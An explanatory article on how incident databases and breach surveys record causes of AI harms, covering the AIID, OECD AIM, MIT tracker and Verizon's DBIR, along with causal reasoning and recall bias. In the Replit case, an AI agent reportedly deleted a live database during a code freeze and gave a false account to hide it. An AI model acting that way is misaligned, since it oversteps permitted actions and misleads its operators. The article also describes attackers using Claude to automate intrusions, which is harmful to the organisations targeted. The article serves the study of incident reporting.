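# How reliable are the causes recorded in AI incident databases and breach surveys?

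## AI incident databases, breach surveys and where their causes come from

An AI incident database, also called an incident repository, is a public collection of reports about events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. The events range from the fatal crash of a self-driving car to a court filing full of invented citations. A breach survey covers some of the same kinds of events, but researchers gather the information by sending questionnaires to organisations, or interviewing their staff, about the security incidents they had and what caused them.

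AI incident databases and breach surveys both record the causes of events, and people then add up those causes. The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sorts one repository's incidents by cause. On its timeline, the share of intentionally caused incidents rises every year from 2021 to 2025. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have used the tracker's output to report on trends. Most of the causes in such totals are reported causes, meaning that someone involved in the event, affected by it or writing about it supplied the cause before any independent check.

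### How the repositories are compiled

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a document, usually a news article but sometimes a legal filing, an academic paper or a social media post. An editor stores the document as a "report", with its wording unaltered, and attaches it to an "incident ID", a short account of the event in the editor's own words. The editor opens a new ID only if nobody has recorded the event yet, so twenty-five articles about one crash count as one incident.

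The AIID's two incident editors wrote its rulebook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The guide requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The AI system must also have helped to produce the harm. Editors decide this with a but-for test, asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They then write a title and a description of about 500 characters, and record the date, the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (whoever chose or operated the system), the harmed parties and the systems involved.

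None of those fields records a cause, so an editor's view of causation appears only in the prose and in the decision to include the event. Atherton and McGregor caution that an "implicated" system need not be solely responsible or technically defective, and they say the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim".

The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 759 incidents in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), and 1,460 in spring 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). By September 2026 the newest entries on its home page had numbers as high as 1697, but that is not a count of incidents, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates.

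Volunteers can submit to the AI Incident Database, but more than half of the submissions reflect what one person found and had time to enter. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 934 were anonymous and the rest came from 123 named people. The database's *About* page credits 3,336 submissions and 902 new incidents to Daniel Atherton, the lead editor.

The intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses programs to do the work that editors do at the AIID. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". Roughly 1,000 events a day concern AI. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, discards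 those that look irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents (where AI led to actual harm), hazards (where it plausibly could have) and unrelated events.

The models next classify each article separately, and the event takes the majority label. If GPT-4o classified an event as an incident but two of its three articles are classified as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. A third model, o3-mini, then uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write the title, the summary and details such as harm type and severity. Finally, the program finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini checks whether any of them describes the same event.

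The AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to enter as a separate event, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can produce a second entry for the same death. The OECD does not verify the accuracy of the articles, and its page gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, about 10 and about 30. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the AIM, several times the size of the AIID. They also found many more duplicates in the AIM than in the AIID, and many more articles about a general pattern than the AIID's human editors let through. The OECD used older machine-learning techniques before November 2024 and has been relabelling the earlier entries since.

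A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also takes submissions from the public. It defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and causes or potentially causes harm, so events that stay private don't count (definition quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The AIID includes near harms alongside harms, the AIM files potential harms separately as hazards, and AIAAIC counts both actual and potential harms as incidents, so their totals aren't directly comparable.

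AI incident databases publish individual cases, while breach surveys publish percentages. Anyone can open a database entry and read the articles behind it, but nobody knows what share of all incidents the entries represent. A survey team starts with a known number of organisations. If 30 of 300 firms blame an AI tool for a breach, the team reports "10 percent" and keeps the 30 events confidential. Fewer people are also involved in recording the cause in a survey. Often a single employee picks it from a list of answers that the researchers wrote.

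### The fields that hold a cause

The AIID's form has no field for a cause, so outside groups add causes afterwards using taxonomies, which are sets of labels they apply to the incidents. The AIID hosts several taxonomies. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) explained that the database does not offer "one canonical source of truth" and that reasonable people will classify the same event differently.

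The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy is the most technical of these. Pittaras and McGregor present it in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, where they acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI incident. An annotator records what the system was for, how it worked, and which technical fault made it fail. News articles nearly always reveal the purpose. To identify the method and the fault, the annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same purpose and draws on expert knowledge.

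In the worked example, incident 72, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The articles made clear that the system's purpose was translation. The annotators inferred the labels "distributional bias" (skewed training data) and "limited training data" from two other translation failures in the database and from what specialists know about such software. The inference is sensible, but they made it without examining Facebook's system.

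Each GMF label has a confidence grade. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a "known" technical failure as one that almost certainly contributed to the incident, and a "potential" failure as one that probably did. "Known" therefore describes the annotator's confidence and does not mean that an investigator confirmed the fault. When Pittaras and McGregor tried the scheme on about 12 percent of the database, they assigned the two grades about equally often.

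MIT's labels are broader, and a software tool assigns them. Mylius (2025), who developed the tool, describes it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. It sends each incident twice to Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. On the first pass, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns the risk and cause labels. On the second, it rates severity from the list of harms alone, because Mylius found that commentary in the articles distorted its ratings. The tool also stores a short justification for every decision so that people can trace mistakes.

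Three of the MIT fields concern cause. "Entity" is AI, human or other; "intent" is intentional, unintentional or other; and "timing" is whether the cause came before or after the system's deployment. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines entity as whichever one "is presented as the main cause", so even a classifier that followed the definition perfectly would reproduce whatever the journalists had chosen to stress.

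| Field | Who assigns it | What it captures | Most frequent values, in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known technical failure (GMF) | Human annotators | A fault that almost certainly contributed | Generalization failure 68; unsafe exposure or access 47; lack of transparency 42 |
| Potential technical failure (GMF) | Human annotators | A fault that probably contributed | Limited dataset 26; distributional bias 25; generalization failure 24 |
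| Entity (MIT) | Language model | The main cause as the reports present it | AI 699; human 281; other 8 |
| Intent (MIT) | Language model | Whether the outcome was expected | Unintentional 560; intentional 416; other 12 |
| Timing (MIT) | Language model | Stage at which the cause arose | Post-deployment 958; pre-deployment 22; other 8 |

("Generalization failure" means that a system performed badly in situations unlike those in its training.) The MIT rows each add up to 988 incidents, fewer than the database holds. The tracker's site covers more. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* gave its coverage as 1,600 AIID incidents in May 2026, while Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 the same spring. The gap probably comes from different dates or ways of counting. MIT reports that about half of all incidents in the fuller set are labeled "intentional", compared with 42 percent in the table.

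### From a deleted database to a label

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an AI agent from Replit that writes and runs code for its users. During a freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The event became incident 1152 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), and at least five people or programs could have influenced the cause recorded there.

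The first account came from Lemkin, the victim, in a series of social media posts that Fortune (2025) and other outlets worked from. Part of his evidence was the agent's reply when he questioned it, in which it described its own commands as unauthorised. A language model generated that reply after the fact, so it is much weaker evidence than a log of what the software did, although headline writers treated it as a confession.

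Amjad Masad, chief executive of Replit, the agent's developer, then wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and that this should never be possible. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes the post and Masad's promise of a postmortem to establish what happened. While Lemkin's version centres on an agent that disregarded instructions, Masad's wording points at least as much to the platform, which let the agent reach live data because of how people had chosen to design it.

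Journalists then described the event in different ways. Of the five articles attached to *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database, one reports Lemkin's claim that the tool deleted the database, while others describe the tool as going "rogue" and lying "to cover its tracks". The five are all news stories and do not include Replit's postmortem.

Atherton, the entry's only editor, was more careful, using "reportedly" throughout the title and description. The entry names Replit as both developer and deployer and lists Lemkin among the harmed. Under the AIID's current definition, whoever selected and operated the system is a deployer, so Lemkin arguably should be listed as one too. Listing him there might well lead readers to ask why he had given an experimental tool access to live records.

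Finally, the classifier assigned the entity "AI", the intent "unintentional", the timing "post-deployment" and the risk category "lack of capability or robustness". These fields can't show that a cause is only "reportedly" true, so anyone who counts incidents by entity will count this one as caused by AI, just like an incident that engineers had examined for months. The AIM also includes this event, but it lost the hedges earlier, in the generated summary. That summary, in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), states as fact that the assistant ignored explicit instructions and invented data to hide its error.

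A proper investigation does not necessarily lead to a more detailed label. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The 25 articles attached to *Incident 4* in the AI Incident Database variously blame a software fault, a poor handover from machine to human, and a safety driver who, according to police, was streaming a television show. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reports on more than 400 pages of documents from federal investigators, which showed that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The classifier labels this crash as AI, unintentional, post-deployment, and lack of capability or robustness, the same labels it gave the deleted database incident.

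### Measuring whether a label is right

To find out how often such labels are wrong, one needs a reference standard, the best available determination of the true cause. For a car crash it could be the finding of a federal investigation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that investigators had established the true cause of 1,000 incidents, and that an AI malfunction was to blame for 200 of them. A repository's labels might compare with their findings like this:

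| | Truly a malfunction | Truly something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as malfunction | 150 | 80 | 230 |
| Recorded as something else | 50 | 720 | 770 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true malfunctions that the repository records as malfunctions: 150 of 200, or 75 percent. Specificity is the share of other incidents that it correctly keeps out of the category: 720 of 800, or 90 percent. Predictive value is the share of recorded malfunctions that really were malfunctions: 150 of 230, or about 65 percent. (Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall" and predictive value "precision".)

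The recorded total of 230 is close to the true 200 only because the 80 false entries more than offset the 50 missing ones. The same labelling overstates a rarer cause much more. If only 40 of the 1,000 incidents were malfunctions, labelling with 75 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity would correctly identify 30 of them and mislabel 96 of the other 960 as malfunctions. The repository would then show 126 malfunctions, about three times the true number, and the predictive value would drop to 24 percent.

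Nobody can yet fill in such a table for the MIT labels. In a pilot check on ten incidents, MIT compared several models' labels with the consensus of two people who read the same reports and were told to use no outside information. This measures how closely the models' labels match people's reading of the reports, so it cannot detect errors in the reports themselves.

Anyone drawing conclusions from the totals has to ask whether the recorded causes are right, whether the data include the relevant incidents, and whether a rising count means rising risk. Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurately causes are classified, but even a flawless classifier can't account for the many harms that never reach a repository. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes people's readiness to report incidents, the frequency of harm per use, and exposure, meaning the amount of opportunity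 for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Atherton and McGregor themselves advise researchers not to present AIID counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure to divide by.

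## What it means to say that AI caused an incident

A recorded cause can be wrong only if there is a right answer to compare it with. For AI incidents the right answer is hard even to state, because "AI caused it" has several meanings. Suppose a criminal gang breaks into a hospital's network through an unpatched flaw in its remote-access software and copies the patient records. Someone who files this as an AI incident could be making any of five claims:

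1. AI was present. The hospital ran an AI scheduling assistant on the same network.
2. An attacker used AI. The gang had a chatbot translate its ransom note.
3. AI contributed. A language model wrote part of the code that got the gang in.
4. The harm would not have happened without AI. The gang could not have written that code itself before the hospital fixed the flaw.
5. AI was the main cause. It mattered more than the flaw, the slow repair or the gang's decision to attack.

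These claims need different evidence. A list of the hospital's software would show that AI was present, and a seized laptop might show that the gang used it. To show that AI contributed, an investigator has to trace a model's output into the break-in itself. Nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without AI. Calling AI the main cause also involves a judgement about who ought to have acted differently, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about it.

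Incident records conflate different claims about AI's role. MIT's "entity" field records the main cause, the AIID's entry rule depends on whether the harm would have happened without AI, and a survey label such as IBM's "AI-driven" attack could mean only that an attacker used AI.

### But-for causes, contributing causes and attributable shares

The AIID's editors apply the but-for test, which counts any factor as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, all else unchanged. A contributing cause is a factor that helped produce the harm, usually together with other conditions that were not enough on their own.

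Most contributing causes are also but-for causes, but not when a backup would have done the same harm. If the gang had a second, human-written program ready to run an hour later, the AI-written code still did the damage, but the hospital would have lost its records without it. Whether AI was a but-for cause also depends on how editors describe the harm. It was a but-for cause of a breach on Tuesday morning, but not of a breach by Tuesday lunchtime, because the second program would have caused one by then. Editors have to decide how much later a harm could have happened and still count as the same harm.

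For a group of incidents, the matching quantity is the attributable share, the fraction that would not have happened without the factor:

attributable share = (incidents that happened − incidents that would have happened without the factor) ÷ incidents that happened

Here is an invented set of 100 breaches, sorted by what each one depended on:

| The breach depended on | Breaches | Avoided without the flaw | Avoided without AI |
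|---|---|---|---|
| Both an unpatched flaw and AI | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| An unpatched flaw only | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| AI only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 60 |

The attributable share is 80 percent for unpatched flaws and 60 percent for AI. These add up to 140 percent because 50 breaches needed both factors. Removing either factor would have prevented those breaches, so they count in both shares. Removing both factors would have prevented 90 breaches. If the gangs' decision to attack were added as a third cause, its share would be 100 percent and the sum would rise to 240 percent.

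The shares can also add up to less than 100 percent. If a backup program was ready to carry out the breach had the first one failed, neither program passes the but-for test, so neither gets a share, even though one of them plainly carried out the breach. A pie chart of causes hides all this because it counts each incident under only one cause.

### How Verizon's 31 percent became an AI statistic

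The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of security incidents that shows how easily a number given for one causal claim can be used for another. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers the year to 31 October 2025 and draws on cases from police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers, among others. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) counts more than 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches. Analysts code each case in a fixed vocabulary with seven main kinds of action (malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental), none of which is AI.

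News reports said that exploiting software vulnerabilities had become the most common way for attackers to get in, at 31 percent of breaches, while the abuse of stolen login details had dropped to 13 percent. Verizon calculated these percentages from 19,905 breaches, leaving out those that began with an employee's error or misuse, so 31 percent is roughly 6,200 breaches. Attackers were exploiting software flaws long before language models existed, so the figure shows how they got in but does not help establish whether any of the five claims about AI is true.

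Verizon's publicity made it less clear whether AI had caused the breaches. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), reports that 31 percent of breaches started with vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world". The sentence announcing the new leading entry point also mentions that "AI-detected vulnerabilities are in the news". On the same day, Shepardson's Reuters story, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026), reported that AI-detected vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen credentials. This looks like a shortened version of the press release's sentence, but it turned a remark about the news into a finding about breaches. GMA News' version of the Reuters story, *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says*, correctly refers to "software flaws" in the text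 but keeps AI in the headline.

In the full headline of *Verizon DBIR*, the security site Hackread went further and credited AI with helping hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31 percent of recent breaches. Thailand's national cyber response team, ThaiCERT, cited Hackread as its source and put the same number in the headline of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Below the headline, ThaiCERT correctly ties the 31 percent to software vulnerabilities and doesn't say how many of those attacks involved AI. Like Hackread and ThaiCERT, Healthcare Innovation had no new data, but in its later headline, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Exploitation Now Leading Cause of Data Breaches, Verizon Report Finds*, it presented AI as the driver of the leading cause.

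Verizon's evidence about attackers' use of AI comes from a separate set of data. According to jcmunera.pages.dev's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), a security practitioner's account of the full report, Verizon and Anthropic analysed 793 malicious Claude users whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. They matched each user's requests to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The median user sought help with 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50.

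The analysts measured novelty by counting the known pieces of malware that already performed the function the user wanted. In Verizon's summary, the median was 55 known examples, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the 9,897 observations involved a technique with one known example or none. This is good evidence that these users mostly wanted help with techniques attackers already knew. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far was "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect".

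That conclusion about novelty does not show whether AI raised the number of attacks. For example, a gang that used one well-known technique against 10 companies a week might use it against 40 with AI. None of the attacks would be novel, but 30 of the 40 would not have happened without AI, so the share attributable to AI would be 75 percent. If the gang instead attacked the same 10 companies and used AI only to save some typing, the share would be zero, but the count of known malware examples would be the same in both cases.

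A count of techniques can also miss what is new about an attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's longer analysis of 832 banned accounts, describes an espionage group that got into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, about as many as dozens of users whom Anthropic rated medium risk. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of the attack in sequence and decide on its own what to do next, and ATT&CK has no entry for that.

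Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of their study year to 56 percent in the second. They say better detection may explain part of the rise. Their risk score measures how worrying a case of misuse is, and they state that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. They chose the 832 accounts because Anthropic had enough detail on them, so the sample isn't representative of all attackers who use AI.

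The larger obstacle is that one dataset covers breached organisations and the other covers accounts banned by a single AI company. Neither the 31 percent nor the technique counts show which breaches, if any, the users of those accounts carried out.

The year-on-year trend gives only an uncertain estimate of AI's effect. The share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw was 20 percent in the previous year's edition. Crediting AI with the entire rise would give it 11 percentage points, about a third of the exploitation breaches and well short of the 31 percent in the headlines. But this assumes that nothing else would have changed without AI, and Verizon's figures suggest otherwise. Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38 percent. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the median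 organisation had 50 percent more of these flaws to fix. Slower repair and a longer list could raise the share of break-ins through unpatched software without any help from AI. However, if people are finding more flaws because they search with AI, then AI also contributes to breaches by making the list longer.

The press release's claim that AI has cut the time defenders have "from months to mere hours" is also unsettled. To check it, researchers would need the dates on which each flaw became public and was first exploited, over several years, and a way to tell which attackers used AI. The situation may also have changed since the data ended in October 2025. As Shepardson noted, Verizon warned that its assessment might already be obsolete, and the figures predate Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws.

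### False citations in court

Nobody doubts that some attackers in the Verizon case used AI, but in a Nebraska criminal appeal it is unclear whether AI was involved at all. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026. The court found two citations to non-existent cases in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked them properly, and she could not explain how they got there. But she said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court struck out the citations and the arguments that rested on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It made no finding about where the citations came from and didn't need to, since lawyers must check their citations however they write their briefs.

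The research firm Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among the 48 entries in its LLM Production Incident Tracker. Its entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but still listed generative AI as the system involved. Including the case broke Axis's published rules, which exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. Part of Axis's screening is a model-based check that must produce an exact quotation from the judgment. Newsroom America points out that such a quotation proves that the words are in the document, but not that they support the label. The outlet could not determine whether a program or a person had made the mistake.

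The evidence in the judgment does not prove that AI was used, let alone that it caused the incident. The entry may still be right, since a lawyer facing discipline has reasons to deny using AI, and language models are known for inventing cases.

Two other cases from 2026 show how much the evidence behind similar entries can vary. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a Nebraska divorce appeal, the court listed 22 problem authorities in one brief, including fictitious cases and made-up quotations from statutes. Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan* records the tool as unspecified AI and notes that the lawyer denied using AI, while the other side asserted that he had. The court said only "potentially AI-generated", but the headline of Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) omitted "potentially". The number and variety of the errors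 make AI a more likely explanation in *Prososki* than in *Smith*, where there were only two errors.

In New Mexico, the lawyer Stephen Aarons admitted using ChatGPT to help prepare a murder appeal. Scarcella (2026) reported for Reuters, in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, that the brief contained police testimony from witnesses who did not exist. We can safely conclude that AI contributed, and the false testimony very likely would not have been there without it. It is less clear that AI was the main cause, since the state's Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt for failing to verify the filing, which places responsibility on him as the person who signed it.

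### A crash with an inattentive driver

In a simplified example, a car's driver-assistance system is steering and controlling the speed on a motorway while the driver, who is supposed to keep watching the road, reads a message. The system fails to recognise a stationary truck, and the car hits it. AI was present and contributed to the crash, since it was controlling the car. An attentive driver or a better system would have braked, so the driver's inattention and the system's failure to recognise the truck are both but-for causes. The Uber crash in Tempe had much the same structure.

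The but-for test is harder to apply because "without AI" can mean different things. If it means the same car with a better detection system, there is no crash. If it means the same driver in an ordinary car, the answer depends on whether he would have read the message while steering the car himself. Some drivers would, but others look away because the system seems to be working, so their inattention is partly an effect of the AI. Requiring a choice between "AI" and "human" as the main cause leaves out the possibility that one produced the other.

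Repositories rarely have the details needed to establish what caused an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the problems that editors met in more than 750 incidents. It found that crashes involving the same vehicle models can have different causes, such as sudden braking on a highway or a misread stop sign, but that reports often lack the technical details to tell them apart. Some reports also group several crashes together. One entry in the database concerns a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, each of which might have had a different mix of causes.

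### A suicide after long chatbot conversations

Now suppose that a man with a history of depression takes his own life after months of conversations with a chatbot. The saved conversations show that AI was present, and there is no attacker. Whether AI contributed depends on what the chatbot said. It contributed if it encouraged his despair or discouraged him from talking to his family, but probably did not if it kept urging him to call a crisis line. News outlets could run the same headline in either case. The conversations can't show whether he would have lived without the chatbot, because his illness, his circumstances and the people around him could also have affected whether he lived.

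Comparing groups can help reveal an effect that a single case can't. Suppose, with invented figures, that 120 of a million heavy chatbot users die by suicide in a year, compared with 100 in a group of a million non-users that is otherwise identical. The excess is 20 deaths, so about 17 percent of the users' deaths (20 of 120) are attributable to chatbot use. Nobody could say which 20 of the 120 people would otherwise have lived through the year. Chatbots might also have hastened some of the other 100 deaths within the same year, which the calculation wouldn't count.

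The excess is also a net figure. If chatbots led to 50 deaths and prevented 30 others, the excess would be 20. An incident repository could at best record the 50 deaths, since a suicide that did not happen is not an incident. In practice, the hardest part of measuring the excess would be finding a comparison group that is similar in every other respect, because lonely or distressed people may be more likely to spend long hours with a chatbot.

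### What editors cannot settle

Better reporting would help with some of these cases, but only up to a point. Paeth and colleagues, two of whom wrote the AIID's current guide, describe four difficulties, three of which concern the boundaries of an incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children had gone into foster care. An editor could reasonably record one incident or one per family, and the choice changes any total that includes the case.

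A chatbot with millions of users can make the same mistake thousands of times. To handle this repetition, the AIID has proposed "variants", which are additional cases that share the causes, system and kind of harm of an incident already on file. Some harms may also not be detectable in any one person. One AIID entry concerns a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues think it unclear whether any individual viewer suffered direct harm, even if the effect on society was serious.

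The remaining difficulty is that editors lack some of the facts. Companies keep some private, and nobody can recover others, for example when logs were never kept or were destroyed. Paeth and colleagues count the answer to the but-for question among the things nobody can know, because it depends on what would have happened in different circumstances. The AIID can still use the question to decide which incidents to admit because it asks only for a probable answer, so an entry reflects an editor's estimate of a but-for cause.

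### Broad inclusion or a strict causal test

The AIID counts an event as an incident if an AI system is only "implicated" in an alleged harm or near harm, and there are good reasons not to require more. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the database, explained that the database collects several reports on each incident because people often disagree about how to characterise one fairly. If editors waited for a proven cause, they would miss early warnings and record mostly events that courts or accident investigators had taken up. Requiring proof would also let a company keep an incident out of the database by refusing to release its logs. Knowing a contributing cause is often enough to prevent a repeat. An engineer who learns that a system missed a stationary truck can fix the fault without deciding how much blame the driver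 deserves.

A strict definition of cause keeps incident totals from rising just because more people use AI. As AI spreads into more cars, offices and phones, it will be present at more accidents even if it causes none of them. If the share of drivers using some AI feature rose from a tenth to half, a database that counted every crash with AI present would record five times as many crashes, even if driving were no more dangerous.

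Definitions of an incident also differ enough to change which entries qualify. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compare the AIID's definition, which requires that AI be "implicated", with the OECD's, which requires that the development or use of AI "caused harm" or infringed rights. Of six entries they examined in the AIAAIC repository, they judged that three might not count as incidents, depending on the definition. One concerned scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions, which Agarwal and Nene attributed to the authors' ethics and the journals' screening. They recommend regular audits to check whether entries meet a database's own criteria. Such an audit would have caught *State v. Smith*.

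The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about which cases to collect and the other is about which to count. A repository can include doubtful cases as long as it records which causal claim the evidence supports. It would label *Smith* "AI use denied, origin not established", *Regan* "AI use alleged and denied", and the New Mexico appeal "AI use admitted". Someone studying how courts deal with false citations could use all three, while someone counting harms that AI helped to produce would use only the last. This approach would leave many entries marked "not established", and Paeth and colleagues expect some of those gaps to remain even if governments make reporting compulsory.

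## How memory, hindsight and self-interest distort a reported cause

Even an entry marked "AI use admitted" depends on what somebody remembered, worked out and was willing to tell. Suppose a survey team asks a firm's security manager which AI incidents the firm had in the past 12 months and what caused each one. The answer could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
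| Forgetting | The reporter leaves out an event or a detail | The manager omits a chatbot's wrong price quote from ten months ago |
| Telescoping | The reporter places an old event inside the survey period | The manager includes a deepfake phone call from 14 months ago |
| Recall bias | One group remembers or reconstructs events differently from another | Managers who have just bought AI security tools search their memories harder than those who haven't |
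| Hindsight bias | Knowing the outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was | After an agent deletes a database, everyone finds its access rights obviously reckless |
| Self-serving attribution | The reporter prefers a cause that puts the blame elsewhere | The firm blames the software vendor, and the vendor blames the firm |
| Ignorance of the cause | The reporter never had the evidence | The firm kept no record of what its agent did, so the manager guesses |

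Suppose two groups of firms had the same number of AI incidents. If both groups forget incidents at the same rate, both counts will be too low, but neither group will look worse than the other. Recall bias, in which one group remembers its incidents more completely, makes that group look worse. The remaining errors can also create a false difference if they are differential, meaning more common in one group or year than in another.

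### Forgetting and recall bias

The idea of recall bias comes from case-control studies, in which epidemiologists ask people with a disease and similar people without it about past exposures, such as drugs or chemicals. *The association between air pollution exposure and childhood cancer*, a review, defines recall bias as a systematic difference in how likely people are to remember and report an exposure, depending on whether they have the disease. It also includes cases where people recall the details of an illness differently depending on their exposure. Recall bias exists if the groups differ in sensitivity (the share of exposed people who report the exposure) or specificity (the share of unexposed people who report none).

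In *Maternal infections and medications in pregnancy*, Bonaventure, Kane and colleagues (2023) found that British mothers of children with cancer under-reported their antibiotic use about as much as other mothers did, although they might be expected to go over their pregnancies far more carefully. The study compared interviews, held about six years after the birth on average, with family doctors' records for the mothers of 1,624 children with cancer and 2,524 controls. Doctors had prescribed antibiotics to about 34 percent of the mothers in each group, but only about 12 percent in each group reported taking any. Of the mothers with a recorded prescription, 23 percent in each group reported taking antibiotics.

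The mothers did not report most of the antibiotics their doctors had prescribed, either because they forgot them or because they never took them, but this was equally true of both groups. The odds ratio was therefore almost the same in the records (0.95) and the interviews (0.96). This ratio compares the odds of exposure in cases and controls, and equals 1 if there is no association.

For tranquillisers and antidepressants, however, control mothers reported 28 percent of the recorded prescriptions and case mothers only 15 percent, the opposite of what the story about anxious mothers predicts. The odds ratio was 1.37 in the records but 1.03 in the interviews, so relying on the interviews would have hidden a possible association. The association was uncertain even in the records, because the margin of error around 1.37 just included 1. Across all the drugs and infections, the odds ratios from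 the interviews ranged from 26 percent too low to 26 percent too high, with no consistent direction.

The Interphone study of mobile phones and brain tumours shows how recall bias could produce an alarming result. Researchers in 13 countries asked people with and without glioma, a type of brain tumour, how much they had used a mobile phone. The heaviest tenth of regular users appeared to have a 40 percent higher risk than people who had never used one regularly. But according to *Mobile Phones, Brain Tumors, and the Interphone Study*, ten people with glioma, and none without it, reported an implausible 12 hours or more a day on calls.

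Researchers could compare the answers of 212 patients and 296 controls with phone companies' records, and the patients' errors were larger. In *Effects of Recall and Selection Biases on Modeling Cancer Risk*, Bouaoun, Byrnes and colleagues (2024) simulated 5,000 studies of 3,000 people each, in which phones had no effect on cancer but patients misreported their use more than controls did. The larger errors moved too many patients into the top category of use, producing a false odds ratio of 1.91 for the heaviest users. This is a bigger effect than the one Interphone found, so faulty answers could account for all of it, although a simulation cannot prove that they did.

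Publicity about a suspected cause can also change what people remember. In *Recall bias, MMR, and autism* (2002), Andrews, Miller and colleagues studied parents of autistic children who had lost skills. Some of the children were diagnosed before publicity wrongly linked autism to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, and others afterwards. Parents in the later group more often recalled that the symptoms began shortly after the vaccination.

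None of these percentages applies to AI incidents, but the mechanism plausibly does. Suppose two firms each fell for an unusually well-written phishing email last spring. One has since bought an AI security product and watched the vendor's presentation on AI-written phishing. Its manager now remembers the email as an AI attack, while the other firm's manager still calls it phishing. A survey would find more AI attacks among buyers of the product, even though the two firms had the same experience. Headlines like those that attributed 31 percent of breaches to AI could similarly change how a whole year's respondents remember their incidents, and the result would look like a rise in AI attacks.

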